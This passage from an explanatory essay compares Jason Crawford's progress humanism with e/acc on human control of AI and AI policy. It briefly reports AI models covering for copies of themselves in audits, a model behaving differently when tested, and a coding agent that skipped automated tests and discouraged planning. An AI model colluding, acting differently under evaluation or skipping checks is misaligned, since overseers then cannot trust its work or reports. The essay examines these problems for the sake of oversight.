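Samuel concedes that successionists have found a real weakness in traditional humanism. People have always changed, and they probably won't look as they do now in a million years. An ethics that protects human beings exactly as they are provides no way to decide which changes to welcome, and she wants a new humanism that provides one. Crawford's emphasis on agency offers part of an answer, because he can ask whether people chose a change and can still reverse it. But people who let a machine rewrite their desires might approve of the result afterwards, whatever it was.

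### Crawford's board of directors

Crawford first set out his answer in "The future of humanity is in management", published by The Roots of Progress on 30 January 2025, and later adapted it for his manifesto. There, in *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, he predicts a fourth age of humanity after the stone, agricultural and industrial ages. The world economy grew by less than a hundredth of a per cent a year in the stone age, a fraction of a per cent in the agricultural age and single-digit percentages in the industrial age. If the pattern continues, annual growth in the coming "intelligence age" will reach double digits.

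He illustrates the scale with energy use. A labourer's muscles deliver about 100 watts, and Americans use about 10,000 watts each, the equivalent of 100 servants working day and night. He expects AI to give each person another 100 assistants for mental work. Using one estimate of the brain's computing power and assuming that the stock of AI chips keeps doubling every ten months, he calculates that the United States will have enough chips for this by about 2037. The calculation illustrates abundance but doesn't predict what the assistants could do, because raw computing power doesn't guarantee any particular skill.

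In his account, people respond by moving up the hierarchy. A programmer becomes the technical lead of a virtual team, a writer becomes an editor, and a scientist runs a laboratory of virtual researchers. When AI can do those jobs too, many more people become chief executives, since running a company takes less skill if the staff never quit or quarrel. When AI can be the chief executive, people still own the company, decide on its goals and judge whether it has met them. He writes, "Humanity will be the board of directors for the economy and the world."

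The main decision left to people would be what they want. Crawford thinks the scarce qualities will be taste, judgment, vision and courage. He also thinks people directing AIs should check facts for themselves, make AIs justify their advice, and dismiss a model that performs badly. AIs that act on their own should file regular reports, undergo audits, and be able to blow the whistle when a person or another AI orders something dangerous. Police and courts would deal with rogue people and rogue machines.

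Since nobody could inspect everything, AIs would check other AIs. One could test a program that another wrote, or several could answer the same question and debate their answers in front of AI judges. Crawford recognizes that this fails if a model audits a copy of itself, because it might cover for the copy. He therefore wants many different models, and calls a single dominant one "a single point of failure". Verdon reached almost the same conclusion from quantum error correction. But Verdon expects competition to produce the variety, whereas Crawford says that human agency "is not automatic or inevitable" and that people have to design for it.

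Parts of the chapter are too optimistic. Crawford describes AI workers as every manager's dream employees, who do whatever they are told and never repeat a mistake once someone has trained it out of them, but such employees wouldn't need auditors and whistleblowers. By February 2026 he was putting more weight on the danger. In a newsletter that month, he discussed a suggestion by researchers at Anthropic that AI failures might look more like industrial accidents than like an AI determinedly pursuing the wrong goal. Crawford found this interesting but doubted that it would last, because a more coherent AI is also better at pursuing the wrong goal. An audit is also of little use if the system behaves differently for the auditor. In the same newsletter, Crawford reported that the testing group Apollo Research had declined to give a formal assessment of one of Anthropic's models because the model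 so often remarked that it was being tested.

His own experience as a manager of AI offers evidence for both sides. In the six weeks of programming he described in March 2026, he took on projects he would never otherwise have had time for. But when he proposed writing a specification before starting his first app, the agent advised against so much process, and he followed its advice. The app became buggy, and he discovered that the agent hadn't been writing automated tests, a very basic precaution. He could spot and correct this because he had spent almost twenty years in the industry. People who start their careers as managers of AI may never acquire that knowledge, so a generation or two later, few of the people supervising AI might be competent to do it.

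Human attention is also limited. Reviewing the work of three or four agents running at once and choosing their next tasks took all of Crawford's attention. Someone who spent eight hours a day checking on 100 assistants would have less than five minutes to review up to 24 hours of output from each. AI managers would have to do the rest of the checking, and the person at the top would depend on their reports. Human boards face the same problem, as when Enron's directors relied largely on what executives told them in approving the partnerships that helped bring the company down in 2001.

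Rapid growth would make it harder for humans to stay in control. In Crawford's simplest model of economic history, the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first took 20 years, the next would take 10, then 5, and infinitely many doublings would fit within 40 years. He points out that this is impossible and that some limit must intervene, and he expects AI to need decades to transform most sectors. Verdon's model is less extreme. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he doesn't believe in growth of this kind and sees "just one big exponential", whose doubling time stays the same. Crawford, the humanist, therefore has more reason than Verdon, the accelerationist, to worry about whether people can keep up.

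### Cowen's messier future

Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind that July, was less concerned with who would be in charge. He expects people to spend a long time rebuilding every human institution around AI. He gave the small example of a job advertised by the Institute for Progress, in which one person with AI agents would do the work of a whole think tank. He thought this might already be possible. Americans took about 40 years to make good use of electricity. Cowen expects AI to spread faster than that, but he dismissed the idea that everything could change within a year or two.

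Cowen expects governments and AI to depend on each other and clash, without ever settling who has the upper hand, and he cited Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as an early case. Officials would threaten AI companies they depend on. He thinks a government might instead swallow AI "like a pill" and become a super-government, but he doesn't expect that. He admitted that the outcome he expects wouldn't be democratic in the traditional sense and said he wasn't sure it would be good, though he thinks the net effect of strong AI is likely to be good.

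His most specific prediction about human control is that people will insist on debating legitimacy, the question of who has the right to rule, for themselves. He expects AIs to become better than people at this debate, but he said, "I don't think we're just going to let them do it." He gave a similar reason for thinking that a country such as Peru will want human advisers to help it adopt AI, even if an AI could do the job better.

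People often prefer a human. They still watch human chess players, even though a phone can beat them. But Cowen also said he couldn't see how anyone would keep a more productive technology out of the market in the long run, because AI work can move to another country. If that holds for law firms and factories, he needs to explain why it wouldn't hold for ministries. Voters may insist on human politicians, and those politicians may end up repeating whatever their AI advisers recommend. Cowen said that anyone facing change on this scale should be broadly agnostic, and that agnostics who are comfortable now ought to be worried.

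### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made human control an explicit goal. In *My techno-optimism* (November 2023), he agreed with accelerationists that delaying most technologies does great harm. He made an exception for AI because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake people and become the dominant species on Earth. Even a benevolent superintelligence bothered him. In Iain M. Banks's science fiction, humans live in luxury while far smarter machines make the important decisions, and Buterin thought this left the humans in the position of pets.

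His alternative, d/acc, would speed up some technologies before others. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He favours technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and tools that help the public judge what is true. A world with strong defences has less need for a powerful authority to keep it safe, so he hopes to avoid both catastrophe and dictatorship.

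Buterin also considered merging with machines, though for a different reason from Verdon, who presents it as the way to join in faster growth. Buterin suggested that brain–computer interfaces could keep a person involved in every step of a decision, making people less tempted to leave the planning to AI. In a January 2025 update, he also proposed requiring large AI chips to get fresh authorisation every week from several international bodies. If AI looked about to become dangerous, withholding authorisation could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

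The brake is hard to reconcile with decentralisation, because whoever can pull it controls the world's chips, which is exactly the sort of power that d/acc aims to prevent. Requiring several bodies to sign reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Brain–computer interfaces have a different weakness. The brain would be the slowest part of the combined system, so users who left more decisions to the machine would tend to outperform the others.

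Buterin and Verdon debated each other in a podcast that the venture capital firm a16z reposted in April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* Both were worried about concentrated power, and they discussed open-source AI as a way of sharing the benefits. The summary for a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes Buterin's d/acc as accelerating more carefully, to avoid "loss of control" as well as concentrated power. The progress movement is closer to Buterin on this point. Crawford spoke alongside him at d/acc Day in 2025, on how people have thought about progress, decentralisation and defence over the past 150 years.

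### Losing control one sensible step at a time

Crawford's plan relies on people staying in charge while they hand over more and more work to AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued that people might lose control even if no AI ever rebels. In their view, economies and governments look after people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Each time AI takes over one of these roles, an institution loses a reason to serve people's interests. Institutions that hold back from using AI fall behind their competitors, and people's loss of influence in one area spreads to others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence a state that no longer needs workers' taxes.

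Suppose a bank uses AI to recommend which loans to approve. Its loan officers overrule the AI less and less because they are usually wrong when they do. A rival lets its AI decide without loan officers and offers cheaper loans in seconds, so the first bank does the same. Regulators can't read millions of decisions, so they use AI to inspect them, and rejected applicants use AI to appeal. Each step benefits those who take it. But if people later decide that the lending rules are unfair, nobody at the bank or the regulator will understand the system well enough to change it, and a bank that tried would lose business.

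In his manifesto chapter, Crawford answers the part of this argument about speed and complexity. He compares it to the futurist Alvin Toffler's 1965 warning that accelerating change would bewilder and crush many people. He says technology also helps people cope with change, and that AI can summarise events, model threats and explain the law. The law, as he rightly points out, is already incomprehensible to anyone who isn't a trained professional and can't afford to hire one. In the bank example, AI could explain to a customer why a loan was refused and to a legislator what a new rule would do.

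This helps only people who still want to make decisions. Crawford acknowledges that people can let AI think for them. He cites the business professor Ethan Mollick's report that students who use ChatGPT for homework without guidance learn less, while those with good guidance can learn much more. In 2026 he shared Anthropic research that found people often ask an AI what to do and accept the answer with little resistance. He concludes that designers should build AI for active users. But many customers may prefer a product that saves them the effort. If so, the market selection that Verdon trusts would work against Crawford's aim.

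Understanding isn't the same as power, either. A tenant can understand an eviction notice perfectly. Crawford's answer is that people will still be owners, yet his chapter also describes an economy in which ownership is nearly all that counts. Economists usually model output as depending on technology (A), capital (K) and labour (L). If AI does all the work, labour drops out and the equation becomes

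output = A × K

In such an economy a strike would achieve nothing, because production wouldn't depend on the strikers. People with shares could live very well, but everyone else would rely on the goodwill of owners or the state. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series, describes this danger. Its title refers to the "resource curse", in which states that live on oil revenue can neglect their citizens. The series argues that this outcome is avoidable and calls for technology and stronger democratic institutions that would keep people economically relevant.

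Pensioners provide some evidence for optimism, because they show that people who produce little can keep a great deal of power. Most no longer work, but they own property and vote, and governments court them. Britain's "triple lock", which Cowen calls a terrible idea that voters love, raises the state pension each year by inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5 per cent, whichever is highest. However, pensioners live among workers who are their children and who expect to grow old themselves. The state still needs those workers, so nobody has yet seen what happens to voting rights when a state needs hardly anyone.

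Law protects human control from competitive pressure better than individual restraint does. American factory owners had little reason to pay for safety until compensation laws raised the cost of accidents for them and their competitors. Legislators could likewise require a person to answer for certain decisions, so that no bank gained by removing its loan officers. The rule would have to make that person do more than click "approve", and countries without such a rule might attract the business.

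## Where do their AI policies agree and part?

Jason Crawford and e/acc's founders disagree about whether people should stay in charge of AI, but they would oppose many of the same proposed rules. Both reject degrowth. They would also reject a pause on AI development, licences for powerful models or the chips that train them, and mandatory official approval before a model is released.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* describes a plan in which companies in several countries would advance slowly and disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

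Crawford's objections to a slowdown are practical. People would wait longer for AI's benefits, and some schemes for enforcing one would need what he calls "a frightening expansion of government surveillance". Beff Jezos and bayeslord, e/acc's founders, object to central control in principle, because they think no planner can model society well enough to know when to hold it back. A slowdown that delayed AI by only a year and could be verified without spying on anyone would therefore weaken Crawford's objections but not theirs.

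### What Crawford would allow

Crawford gave his fullest list of AI policies in his 2024 dialogue with Collier. He supports thorough testing of models before release and monitoring afterward. He wants companies to adopt something like responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits in advance to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. He also wants to strengthen society's defenses against pandemics, cyberattacks and similar threats, whether or not AI causes them.

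He opposes new government agencies to regulate AI, especially any that would have to review and approve systems before release. He thinks such an agency would be even worse if its officials believed they had to require that systems be "proven safe". He also opposes licences for GPUs (the chips that train most AI models), GPU clusters and individual training runs, along with any global tracking system to enforce those licences.

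Crawford dislikes approval agencies because of what happened with nuclear power. In his June 2023 essay for The Roots of Progress, *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, he feared that an AI agency demanding proof of safety would end up like the nuclear regulator, "where nothing gets approved and progress stalls for decades". He preferred the US transport department's treatment of self-driving cars, which companies have developed and put on the road gradually. He still welcomes the modern habit of testing technologies earlier. Early cars had no seat belts or turn signals, and many early X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation damage. Engineers learned from such disasters, but only after people had been hurt.

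The list leaves unclear who would make a reluctant company do the testing. In a reply on the Progress Forum, collected in *All of James Babcock's Comments + Replies*, Crawford called AI safety a real issue but "mostly a job for the technologists and founders" who build and deploy AI. He told Collier that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was rather like Underwriters Laboratories, which began devising tests for electrical parts, firefighting equipment and building materials in the late nineteenth century. But Underwriters Laboratories was backed by insurers, who lost money when buildings burned down, and METR has no equivalent backers. Crawford's own history of factory safety suggests one remedy, making AI companies pay for the harm they cause.

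Collier had no fixed view on any particular measure, but she replied that "competent, knowledgeable regulatory agencies can be good for an industry", citing aviation. The example is a good one because American officials must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, and the industry has grown enormously under that system. Passengers might well have been slower to trust flying without it. But aviation regulators have a century of crashes to learn from and a fairly clear idea of what makes an aircraft safe. Nobody yet has a comparable standard for an AI system that can do thousands of different jobs, so an AI agency would have to approve models before release without knowing quite what to look for.

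### The Institute for Progress in Washington

The Institute for Progress has turned the movement's general outlook into detailed proposals. In its March 2025 advice to the White House on the AI Action Plan, it urged the government to set up "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build AI data centres drawing at least five gigawatts, the output of several nuclear power stations (Institute for Progress, 2025). In return, the companies would have to protect their models against foreign spies. The institute reasoned that AI developers are racing each other, so any company that pays for enough security on its own may fall behind.

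It also asked for public research on the scale of the Human Genome Project into interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Another proposal would have a government team assess how new American and foreign models could affect national security. The institute also supported open-source AI, except for models that would give attackers a large advantage in areas such as biological weapons.

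Its advice on chips conflicts most with e/acc's distrust of central control. At the time, the rules let companies in most countries import up to 1,700 advanced chips each without a licence. The institute pointed out that a smuggler could set up 60 shell companies and import about 100,000 chips, as many as the largest data centres then under construction would hold. It recommended much lower limits for suspected smuggling centres, with exceptions for chips that could report their location. It also wanted to restrict the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

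President Trump instead allowed sales to China of the H200, a more powerful chip, in December 2025. The institute had examined the effects of such sales in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. It estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

Crawford might object to some of this, since he opposes licences for GPUs and a global system for tracking them, while the institute recommends export licences and chips that report their location. The institute limits location reporting to exported chips and rules out "kill switches", but a government that could locate every exported chip would be partway to tracking chips in general.

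The institute's main AI project is *The Launch Sequence* (2025), a collection of essays proposing what the United States should build before AI becomes much more powerful. Some essays propose science projects, such as automated laboratories for discovering materials and a system for repeating published experiments to check their results. Others propose security projects, such as using AI to repair the open-source software that critical systems depend on, detecting new diseases early, and finding "sleeper agents", AI models with hidden harmful behaviour. In January 2026 the institute invited further proposals and offered $10,000 for each one it published.

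The foreword, *Preparing for Launch*, explains why markets won't do all of this on their own. Companies have little reason to test a medicine they can't patent, and they don't bear all the losses if criminals misuse their models. The institute agrees with critics that licensing every model above some threshold of computing power would be brittle. But it also says that misuse and misalignment "could well cause real harm in the near future", and that only about 2 per cent of AI papers deal with preventing them. It considers the harm from delay too, citing an estimate that a set of achievable medical technologies, including better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, would save about 3.6 million lives a year.

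The foreword credits progress studies, d/acc and the idea of choosing which technologies to develop first. It also denies that technological progress is an "otherworldly force" that solves the most important problems first. An e/acc follower who took the *Notes* literally would find that hard to accept.

### Who counts as e/acc in politics

E/acc has no think tank of its own, and journalists often use "accelerationist" for anyone who wants lighter rules on AI. The clearest link between e/acc's founders and lobbying is Alliance for the Future, a small Washington nonprofit that opposes restrictions on AI. Its *About Us* page lists Guillaume Verdon as a board member and "a founder of the Effective Accelerationism movement".

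Progress writers could have written most of Alliance for the Future's manifesto, which doesn't sound much like Verdon's physics. The group blames decades of stagnation for America's troubles and warns that progress in AI is "far from a done deal". It quotes the investor Peter Thiel against the idea that technology has "a momentum or will of its own", which is very close to Crawford's complaint about e/acc. It also borrows a line from James Pethokoukis, who compared a government department for AI to a department for the whole economy.

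The manifesto's central legal principle is that governments should ban harmful acts and leave the technology alone. Fraud is illegal whether the criminal uses email or AI, and nobody punishes the inventors of email. The manifesto opposes new agencies and licensing schemes on the grounds that established companies use them to lock out competitors. Crawford shares the worry about agencies, but he also wants developers to test and monitor their models, and the manifesto doesn't list similar safeguards.

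Other people in the same campaigns have weaker ties to e/acc. Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan endorsed it but didn't write its founding texts. In the notes to *Accelerate or Die!*, Joe Lonsdale called e/acc an important movement that "resonates with us". Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, have paid for political campaigns against AI regulation, but that alone doesn't make them followers, since someone can want fewer rules for AI because they own part of an AI company.

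### The fight over SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have made developers of the most powerful models follow safety requirements and report safety incidents, and it passed the state Senate 32–1, according to Fortune (2024). It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and its main duties concerned catastrophes, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to write safety plans and test their models, but they wouldn't have needed a licence or official approval to release them.

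Much of this matches what Crawford told Collier he wanted. An early version of the bill would also have created a new state agency, which he didn't want, but legislators removed that provision in August. Neither he nor the Institute for Progress seems to have campaigned for or against the bill. The Progress Conference later listed Wiener as a speaker, so sponsoring the bill evidently didn't make him unwelcome there.

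Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists both Alliance for the Future and Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, as opponents of SB 1047. (Despite its name, the Chamber of Progress is a technology trade group and isn't part of the progress movement.) In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in technology. Wiener accused the firm and Tan's Y Combinator of making "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*, an article critical of the firm, also describes the firm's campaign as full of false claims.

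Brian Chau, then the director of Alliance for the Future, argued more specifically in From the New World's *Need to Know* that SB 1047 would have held developers responsible for what other people did with their models, even after those people had modified them. He compared this to punishing a carmaker because a customer mounted a machine gun on a car and shot people.

The bill dealt with catastrophes rather than every crime, though Chau was right that nobody could publish general-purpose software if they had to answer for every crime committed with it. Fitting a machine gun also takes a gun and some skill, while removing a published AI model's safeguards can be cheap, as Chau himself said of modifications in general. If a developer knows people will probably do this and the result could help them build a weapon, it may be the last party able to prevent the harm. Workers' compensation laws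 rested on a similar judgment about employers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Nancy Pelosi, several other Democrats in Congress, and many academics had also opposed it, so the veto shouldn't be credited to e/acc. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills in the same month.

### Federal override of state laws

After SB 1047, the industry tried to stop states from passing such laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Its supporters cut it to five years, renamed it a "temporary pause" and tied it to federal money for broadband, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The institute judges that the moratorium would have removed nearly all state laws aimed at AI and replaced them "with nothing".

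Alliance for the Future had supported the moratorium. In *After Reconciliation*, it argued that large companies could afford to comply with fifty sets of rules while smaller developers and nonprofit labs could not. It also pointed out that states would have kept their general laws on safety, privacy and child welfare.

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order seeking a single "minimally burdensome" national standard for AI, and in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported. Between those dates, Alliance for the Future joined a letter organised by the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* is milder than the manifesto, because in it Alliance for the Future accepts that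 somebody should govern AI and asks for a short pause on certain state laws while Congress writes national ones.

Overriding state AI laws is an odd cause for anyone who believes the *Notes*. Jezos and bayeslord imagined an archipelago of communities trying out different systems of government, and fifty states with their own AI laws are about as close to that as the United States gets. A supporter of override could answer that the states' experiments affect one another. Few companies would build one model for California and another for Texas, so the strictest large state could end up setting the rules for everyone. That is a reasonable point, but it supports a national law better than it supports pausing state laws without a national law to replace them.

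Some people near the progress movement also want federal override. Taylor Barkley, the policy director of the Abundance Institute, wrote that even an imperfect federal law would be far better than fragmentation. Crawford admires Eli Dourado, the institute's former chief economist. The Institute for Progress didn't include override among the six subjects on which it advised the White House, but it sent that advice before the Senate vote and might have included override had it written later.

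The table compares six measures. A blank cell means that none of the statements described above takes a clear position.

| Measure | Progress movement | E/acc and its allies |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for models, chips or training runs | Crawford opposes them; the Institute for Progress calls licensing by computing power brittle | Alliance for the Future opposes licensing schemes |
| A new agency to approve models before release | Crawford opposes it | Alliance for the Future opposes new agencies |
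| Testing before release | Crawford supports it; the Institute for Progress wants a government team to evaluate models for national security | |
| California's SB 1047 | | Alliance for the Future and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it |
| Federal override of state AI laws | Barkley, at the Abundance Institute, supports it | Alliance for the Future supports a temporary version |
| Limits on chip exports to China | The Institute for Progress supports them | |

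The policies in the two columns don't directly conflict. Beyond their shared objections, Crawford and the Institute for Progress list things that companies and governments should do about AI's dangers, while Alliance for the Future mostly lists things they shouldn't do.

### The 2026 midterms

The investors who fought SB 1047 then moved into elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums), began in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it thought were holding AI back. In *The AI factions* (2026), Kate Gage lists its largest donors as Andreessen and Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman, who gave $25 million together. Particle News also names Lonsdale among the first backers, but neither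 source lists Verdon.

Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favours regulation, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it supporting or opposing Bores. He lost in June. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". A losing candidate has reason to say that, but he may have been right. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that by late October the AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

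The November results were bad for Leading the Future. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, and so did the super PACs' biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), Molly White found that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with results by the next morning. Her totals combine the two industries, so they don't show how AI money did alone.

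It was also a bad year for Republicans. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many of these candidates would probably have lost anyway. In the figures that Gage cites, groups that wanted more regulation outspent groups on the industry's side, $44.4 million to $27.9 million. It isn't clear whether the industry's total includes all of the more than $30 million that The Intercept says Leading the Future routed through new Delaware companies.

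Local votes are more direct evidence of public opinion. Gage reports that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry, and that 56 per cent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The Institute for Progress had taken AI's risks seriously, but it also wants data centres built much faster, so these voters rejected part of its programme too.

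### Is maximal accelerationism a liability?

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI and wants AI to advance, had warned technology's supporters about roughly this outcome in his April 2026 essay *Failing the Future*. He uses "accelerationists" to mean Leading the Future and its allies in government and industry, most of whom have never called themselves e/acc. He thinks their demand for as little regulation as possible is closer to a "luxury belief" than a policy platform, and that it will fail over three periods.

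He expects comprehensive regulation to come anyway in the long run. People who have spent years denying the need for it won't have proposals ready, so others will write the laws. Over the next few years, he expects careless companies, with nothing to restrain them, to cause harm that makes the public angrier. In the 2028 presidential primaries, he expects populists in both parties to attack AI, while moderates will have no record of dealing with its risks that they can defend.

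Leicht wants supporters to pass a law after the midterms that moderates could campaign on. He wants it to include at least help for workers and some outside oversight of AI companies. He also wants donors to support sympathetic moderates instead of attacking people like Bores, whose proposals many in the industry could have accepted. He doesn't expect Leading the Future to agree, so he hopes other donors who want faster AI will set up more moderate groups.

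Crawford had made the central point three years earlier in *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, which called safety "the only politically viable path". He argued that a worried public will look for solutions, and will adopt someone else's if supporters of technology offer none.

Events since April fit Leicht's argument fairly well. Bores's defeat is the main evidence against it, since other politicians may have learned to avoid the subject. But Leicht had acknowledged that Bores might lose. He argued that a campaign of fear works only if everyone can see that the money decided the result, and both sides spent heavily in that race.

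Leicht's remedy is the weaker part of his argument. Voters who dislike data centres because of their electricity bills may not care whether an outside expert has audited a model. Leicht admits that he doesn't know what a moderate should say in a debate when an opponent calls for a pause to protect jobs. He sensibly wants campaigners to test possible answers with voters now, but they may find that none works.

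### Do small safeguards lead to bigger ones?

Critics of Leicht and Crawford usually reply that moderate rules won't stay moderate. Alliance for the Future argues that "once the crackdown begins, like with nuclear energy, it becomes much harder to undo." A reader of Crawford's 2023 essay made the argument more carefully, objecting only to "too much safety too soon" because nobody can foresee the right precautions for systems that don't exist yet. On this view, early rules will probably be wrong, and they will be hard to remove.

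This is worth taking seriously because officials get blamed when something they approved does harm, but rarely for a useful product that never appeared, so they have an incentive to keep asking for more evidence. Companies that have already paid to comply may also want the rules to stay, since they keep out competitors. Even Collier, who is much more worried about AI than Crawford is, gave him the example of nuclear power. She thinks reasonable fears of nuclear weapons helped produce terrible overregulation of nuclear power in the United States, and that people who raise the alarm about a real risk can't easily control how strongly the public reacts.

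But nuclear power is awkward evidence for refusing safeguards. American regulators tightened their rules considerably after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when the public was already frightened. An industry that avoids early precautions may make such an accident more likely, and will have less credibility after one. Other regulated industries have fared better. Steel mills stayed open under compensation laws, and airlines have operated under strict safety rules for generations.

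Both sides are guessing whether moderate rules would do more to prevent severe restrictions on AI or to bring them about. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that without any safeguards there is a 40 per cent chance of severe restrictions by 2030. Moderate rules might halve that chance by preventing accidents and reassuring voters, but add 10 points by giving officials powers that they later expand. The total would fall to 30 per cent, and the rules would be worth having even for someone who cared only about speed. If the rules reassured hardly anyone and cut the original risk only to 35 per cent, the same 10 points would bring the total to 45 per cent, and the critics would be right.

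The kind of rule probably matters more than how strict it is at first. An approval agency can stop a product by not deciding, so its power can grow without a new law. Duties to test models and publish the results, or to pay for damage, don't work that way. This supports the distinction in Crawford's list but doesn't fully defend it, because a government can't license models until somebody has worked out how to test them, and compulsory testing would help it learn how.

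California and New York may soon provide better evidence about the warning of crackdowns. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a narrower bill from Wiener, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York has since adopted a modified version of Bores's safety bill. Neither law requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model. If legislators in either state add that requirement without a serious accident to prompt them, the warning will look much stronger.

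## Why are the two so often treated as one?

Jason Crawford and e/acc's founders oppose many of the same AI laws, and critics tend to call anyone who opposes them an accelerationist. The label describes how fast someone wants AI to develop, but not why. In 2025 the organisers of a Harvard debate gave Crawford the accelerationist's seat. In 2023 Marc Andreessen wrote a manifesto that drew on both movements, and many people now treat it as e/acc's main text.

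### The empty chair at Harvard

On 5 November 2025, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, held a discussion about AI. The announcement, *AI Triad*, described three camps. Accelerationists see AI as "a force for human progress". Safetyists fear existential risks that outpace people's ability to control them. Skeptics distrust talk of both salvation and doom, and worry about AI making existing inequalities worse.

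The audience could easily guess which camp each speaker belonged to, though the announcement didn't label them. Brian McGrail worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned with dangers from advanced AI. Amba Kak co-led the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the concentration of power in technology companies. By elimination, the audience would take Crawford for the accelerationist.

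According to *AI Triad*, Alma Mater's report on the event, Crawford compared AI to the steam engine and returned to his idea of a coming "intelligence age". He speculated that the economy could then grow by 20 per cent a year, which would double it in less than four years. He expected good results if people managed AI well. Beff Jezos and bayeslord would have objected to that condition, because they doubt that anyone can manage AI.

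McGrail agreed with much of what Crawford said. He wanted leading developers to disclose more, submit to outside audits and test their models before release, but he didn't want heavy-handed regulation yet. Crawford also favours testing before release. They differed more over pace. McGrail disliked the race between AI companies and thought the government might need to slow it. He argued that even a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe justified precautions, just as a 10 per cent chance of a crash would justify staying off a plane.

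The main worry of Kak, the skeptic, was that a few giant companies control AI's development. McGrail shared this worry, as does e/acc's founder, Guillaume Verdon, but Crawford didn't stress it in his opening remarks. Verdon's remedy is to spread AI as widely as possible, but Kak told the audience that giving people access to a model doesn't give them a fair share of the value it creates.

Alma Mater doesn't report Crawford accepting or rejecting the accelerationist label. He had a chance to object, because the moderator, law professor Jonathan Zittrain, invited everyone to improve the terms, and Kak suggested finding more optimistic ones. Even if he didn't object, that wouldn't prove much, because the label was "accelerationist", not "effective accelerationist", and he is an accelerationist by the center's definition.

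The Berkman Klein Center's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a course built around the same triad, defines accelerationists as people who generally believe AI "will dramatically improve the human experience". This definition may suit Crawford better than it suits e/acc's founders. He believes AI will do this, whereas someone who took *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* literally could want AI to develop quickly without expecting any human experience to remain.

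Few people apply the definition so strictly. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) credited the triad to Zittrain and named Andreessen as its accelerationist. Less than three weeks later, Crawford filled that role. Tran wrote that accelerationists see AI as "an inevitable and potentially utopian force", but Crawford has argued for years that progress isn't inevitable.

Zittrain's triad sorts people by how much good or harm they expect from AI and which harms worry them most, but not by who they think should benefit. If he had asked the panel whether it would count as success for machines to spread across the galaxy after humanity had died out, Crawford would have said no, and McGrail and Kak would surely have agreed. A successionist would have said yes, but nobody on the panel held that view.

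In fairness, Zittrain was trying to get people with different worries to talk to each other, and three camps are easier to discuss over lunch than six. In January 2024 the Berkman Klein Center had promoted an article by Ethan Zuckerman that described only two camps, "doomers" and "accelerationists", and Kak didn't clearly fit either. When Zittrain asked the audience to hum for the camp they agreed with, some people were unsure or felt they belonged to more than one.

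He had introduced the triad by contrasting people in Berkeley who fear AI with people in San Francisco who want to speed it up. Crawford holds his conference in Berkeley, on a campus run by the organisation behind LessWrong, a forum where people have long worried about AI. E/acc held its big party in San Francisco.

### What Andreessen took from each movement

Andreessen wrote about progress before e/acc existed. In his 2020 essay "It's Time to Build", he complained, much like progress writers, that America no longer built enough housing, infrastructure and factories. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) returned to this theme and added material from e/acc and its sources.

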